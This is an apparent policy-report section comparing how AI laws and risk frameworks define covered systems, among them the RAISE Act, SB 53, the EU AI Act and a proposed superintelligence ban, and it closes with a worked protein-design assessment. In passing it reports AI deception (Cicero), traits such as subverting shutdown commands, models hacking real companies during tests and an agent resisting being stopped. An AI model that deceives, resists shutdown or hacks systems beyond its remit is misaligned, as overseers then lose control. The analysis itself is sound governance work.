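The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used spending on computing power instead of revenue. It also counted some models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. This addressed the possibility that a smaller model could inherit a larger one's abilities for much less than the original cost. However, the rule was based on the source of a model's abilities and did not consider what those abilities were, so it could not distinguish a model distilled for translation from one distilled for hacking.

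### Dangerous abilities

A law could cover any system with dangerous abilities, instead of using breadth, computing power or revenue as a proxy. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest in this direction. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

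Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence defines it in two ways, one based on breadth and one on a specific ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published before introducing the bill, proposed to ban systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also proposed to ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if it is narrow. The first definition in the introduced bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

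The difference in wording could decide whether a system is banned. Suppose regulators tested a system on 100 tasks, and it beat people on 40, matched them on 30 and did worse on 30. The summary's wording would ban the system because it matches or exceeds people on 70 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The introduced wording would not, because the system beats people on fewer than half the tasks. As with AlphaFold, the result also depends on how regulators divide up the tasks. If they split each of the 40 tasks it won into two, the system would beat people on 80 of 140 tasks, which is a majority.

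The clause about disempowerment applies regardless of how many tasks a system can do. It probably covers few additional narrow systems, because a system would need something like Carlsmith's strategic awareness to plan disempowerment. A system that was superhuman at hacking but knew little else might still qualify if it understood enough about governments and infrastructure.

The bill also bans systems that have any one of six "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. The libertarian magazine Reason adds the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The earlier announcement, Office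 of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a dangerous ability that the ban would cover.

Some of these traits occur in narrow systems. Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but it deceived the people it played against, so a literal reading of the deception trait would cover it. Programs that search for better neural network designs have automated a small part of AI research for years. A regulator could exclude such systems by asking how far each trait brings a system towards superintelligence, but it would then be judging the system's wider abilities again, and the trait would no longer work as a simple trigger.

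The main objection to the list is that it covers AI that people already use. In Reason, Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors say in their own announcement that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies have already built, since it bans possessing such a system as well as developing, funding or deploying it. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", although Casar has pointed to the bill as a model for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement alone.

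The objection is correct about the bill's scope for the leading general models. Whether that scope is a fault depends on whether today's models are already too dangerous. Supporters could answer that a ban should cover systems that hacked into real companies during tests. But this answer conflicts with presenting the bill as a measure against a future superintelligence, and with Roll Call's report that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects on different grounds in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports creating an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

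The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Combining a list of abilities with a computation threshold makes sense, because a regulator can check the planned amount of computation before training starts but can test abilities only once there is something to test.

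Definitions based on ability can be hard to apply. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed that a federal definition of AI include systems that may be able to cause a widespread loss of human control over critical infrastructure. That could cover a narrow program that runs a national grid, which laws based on breadth would miss. But the amendment also lists signs of self-awareness, including the ability to keep and use "an internal model of itself over time". A driverless car has to keep track of its own position, speed and size, so on a loose reading it would show a sign of self-awareness.

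### The five example systems under these laws

The four triggers give very different results for the five example systems from the beginning. In the table, the trigger for use comes from the AI Act, the one for breadth and computing power from the AI Act and SB 53, the one for developer size from the RAISE Act, and the one for dangerous abilities from the precursor traits in S. 5493.

| System | Use | Breadth and computing power | Developer size | Dangerous abilities |
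|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Missed: games are not on the list | Missed: one task | Missed: not a frontier model | Missed: no listed trait |
| Protein-design model | Usually missed: not a listed use, and exempt if built only for research | Usually missed: too specialised or too small | Missed: not a frontier model, even if the company is large | Caught if it can help design a biological weapon |
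| Driverless car | Caught, but vehicle law sets most of the requirements | Missed, unless its software runs on a large general model | Missed, with the same exception | Probably missed |
| Chatbot | Caught only in a listed use, such as ranking job applicants | Caught if its model passes the threshold | Caught if its developer also earns enough | Caught if its model has a listed trait, as leading models probably do |
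| General coding agent | Caught only in a listed use | Same as the chatbot | Same as the chatbot | Caught if it can hack or automate AI research |

None of the triggers applies to the chess engine, which is the right result. The use trigger covers the car, which is appropriate because the car's main danger is a crash.

Rules based on breadth and developer size treat the chatbot and the coding agent the same if they run on the same model. That fits the view that risk depends on generality, but the thresholds don't reflect the agent's greater access. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally.

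The protein-design model is the worst fit. The only trigger that clearly covers its potential for misuse is in a bill that is unlikely to pass. The revoked executive order would have covered the model if it was large enough. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which helps universities but doesn't address what someone else might do with a downloaded copy.

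Each added trigger would also catch harmless systems, so adding triggers might not solve the problem. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 AI products, of which ten are dangerous. One trigger catches six of the ten and wrongly catches 5% of the rest, or about 50 products. A second, independent trigger has the same error rates. A law that covers products caught by either trigger would cover, on average, 8.4 dangerous products and about 97 harmless ones. Requiring both triggers would reduce those numbers to 3.6 and about 2.5. SB 53 and the RAISE Act take the stricter approach, requiring breadth, computing power and, for most duties, revenue. They therefore burden few harmless systems and leave narrow dangerous ones to other laws.

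### Deciding how closely to look

Risk frameworks can be more flexible than laws, because an assessor can examine a system's particular features without putting it in a legal category. Anthony Barrett and colleagues recommended in 2022 that organisations assess how general a system is and use the answer to help decide how deeply to review it. A program that can do only one job has few unintended uses, and reviewers can check most of them, but a general model has too many to list. Its reviewers therefore need to put more effort into finding misuses and unexpected failures.

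This is a good use of generality, because a broader system gives reviewers more to examine. But ending the review at a low score would be a mistake. Barrett and colleagues also wanted assessments to consider factors that could lead to a catastrophe, and a single such factor can justify a deep review of a narrow system. For example, a program that only launches missiles deserves more scrutiny than a homework assistant with many functions.

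In 2025, Ze Shen Chin applied pathway modelling to catastrophic AI risks, an approach that starts from the harm instead of the system. Chin describes six kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control, and traces each step by step from the first hazard to the harm. Assessors can then ask which steps a particular system makes easier and where people could intervene.

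Some invented numbers show how this separates breadth from dangerous skill. Suppose an expert group attempts a biological attack. It has a 2% chance of finding a design that would work, a 10% chance of making it, a 50% chance of releasing it without being stopped and a 1% chance that the result permanently destroys humanity's future. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of the whole sequence is:

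0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

| Change | Effect on the total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised tool makes a working design ten times as likely | × 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A general assistant makes each of the first three steps half as likely again to succeed | × 3.4 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| The group uses both, and their effects multiply | × 34 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| The group uses both, but safeguards make the second step a tenth as likely | × 3.4 | About 1 in 30,000 |

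Breadth matters here because the assistant helps with several steps, but the specialised tool adds more risk because it helps so much with just one. Other numbers could reverse the order. A pathway is useful even when nobody knows the numbers because, as the last row shows, one good safeguard on a step that everyone has to pass can offset help from both kinds of system.

The model's main weakness is that it depends on someone listing the steps in advance. It works better for misuse of a specialised tool, where experts know roughly what an attacker would have to do, than for loss of control of a general agent, which might find a route nobody listed. Before the 2026 test incidents, few assessors would have listed finding an email provider that doesn't ask for a phone number as a step towards publishing malicious software.

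### Tiers and narrow alternatives

Aguirre proposes to regulate systems by how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system weak in all three would face no special requirements. One strong in a single property might need approval, depending on its risk and use. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register it before training and show, with independent audits, that it was safe enough to deploy. A system strong in all three would need approval of a safety plan before training began. Aguirre would prohibit any such system that needed more than 10²⁷ operations to train until governments agreed to lift the limit.

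The coding agent would be in the tier for systems strong in all three properties. The chatbot would be strong in generality and intelligence, and the car in autonomy and intelligence, so both would be one tier down. This separates the chatbot from the agent, which laws based on computing power do not do.

The tiers are less helpful for the protein-design model. It is strong in intelligence, but its tier is unclear because whether it counts as general depends on how the assessor counts tasks in biology. If it is not general, it falls in the same tier as a chess engine that only analyses positions, even though it could help someone design a virus and the chess engine could do little harm. The proposal allows for this by making the requirements in that tier depend on use. But then the number of properties does little to determine the requirements, and the assessor has to judge the application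 anyway.

Organisations that buy AI can follow a simpler rule from a 2026 study of policing, which recommends preferring a narrow tool where one is viable. For example, a police force that wants written records of interviews could buy a program that only transcribes speech instead of a general assistant that also summarises, answers questions and drafts reports. Officers would have fewer ways to misuse it, and the force could test it more thoroughly. Testers can check all ten pairs of functions in a five-function product for unexpected interactions, but a product with 50 functions has 1,225 pairs.

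The rule removes abilities that the buyer doesn't need. It doesn't make the job itself less dangerous, so a program that wrongly identifies suspects does the same harm whether it is narrow or general. The rule also relies on the seller's description, because a transcription product may run on a general model with its other functions hidden. In biology the rule could increase the danger, since a specialised design tool might produce excellent designs where the general assistant it replaced gave only mediocre advice. A narrow tool should therefore count as "viable" only if it can do the job and is less dangerous than the general one in the setting where people will use it.

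### Assessing a protein-design model

Suppose two laboratories each have a product they call a "protein-design model". The first lab trained its model from scratch on harmless enzymes, and its own scientists run it on a closed computer. The second lab's model combines a large language model with a biological one, anyone can download it, and an agent uses it to plan experiments in an automated laboratory. Both products propose proteins that might bind to a chosen target. An assessor could compare them on five points.

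| What to examine | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Designs one family of enzymes | Designs many kinds of molecule, reads papers and writes code |
| Goals | Returns one sequence per request | Tries to improve results over months of experiments |
| Access | A few scientists can use it, and it can only show them text | Anyone can copy it, and the lab's version can order experiments |
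| Dangerous skill | Little knowledge of toxins or pathogens | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| Shared parts | None with other products | Inherits the abilities and flaws of its base model |

The assessor can measure breadth by giving the system unrelated tasks and briefly retraining it, as with the parcel assistant. These tests would quickly show that the second system can write software, even if its normal interface doesn't include that function.

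To assess goals, the assessor can check for the three conditions from the off-switch example: relevant actions, a model of their effects and a long horizon. The first system has none of these, but the second may have all three, because its agent can order experiments, its language model encodes the fact that people can end a project, and it works towards results over months. The assessor should therefore test whether the second system resists being stopped, although the conditions alone don't show that it will. Running this test on the first system would be a waste of time.

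Access has to cover both what a system can reach and who can use it. If the second laboratory disconnected its robots, its agent could no longer run experiments, but copies that other people had already downloaded would be unaffected. Putting the first model online for anyone to use would change its access but not its weights, and its main protection would then be its lack of dangerous skill.

Dangerous skill matters most for misuse, and a low score for breadth doesn't show whether a model has it. The assessor could test both models safely against existing laboratory measurements, as Wang, Li and colleagues did with language models. Suppose a third laboratory's model resembled the first except that it had learned mainly from proteins that help viruses infect people. It would be just as narrow, free of goals and closely held, but by far the most dangerous of the three if somebody stole it.

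The assessor can use shared parts to identify which other systems to check. If the assessor finds a flaw in the second product's base model, the makers of other products built on that model need a warning. The first laboratory has nobody to warn about flaws in its weights, but it should still tell others if a flaw came from a widely used data set.

A single total score would hide most of this. Suppose the assessor rates each of the five points from 0 to 4. The third laboratory's model gets 4 for dangerous skill and 0 for everything else, for a total of 4 out of 20. A harmless office assistant could get 2 for breadth, 1 for goals, 2 for access, 0 for dangerous skill and 2 for shared parts, for a total of 7. An assessor going by the totals would review the office assistant first. Setting a separate limit for each point would avoid this, because a 4 for dangerous skill would lead to a close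 review whatever the other scores were.

The assessment also needs a date. If the first laboratory let an agent run the enzyme model overnight and order experiments, the model's breadth and skill would stay the same, but its scores for goals and access would be out of date.
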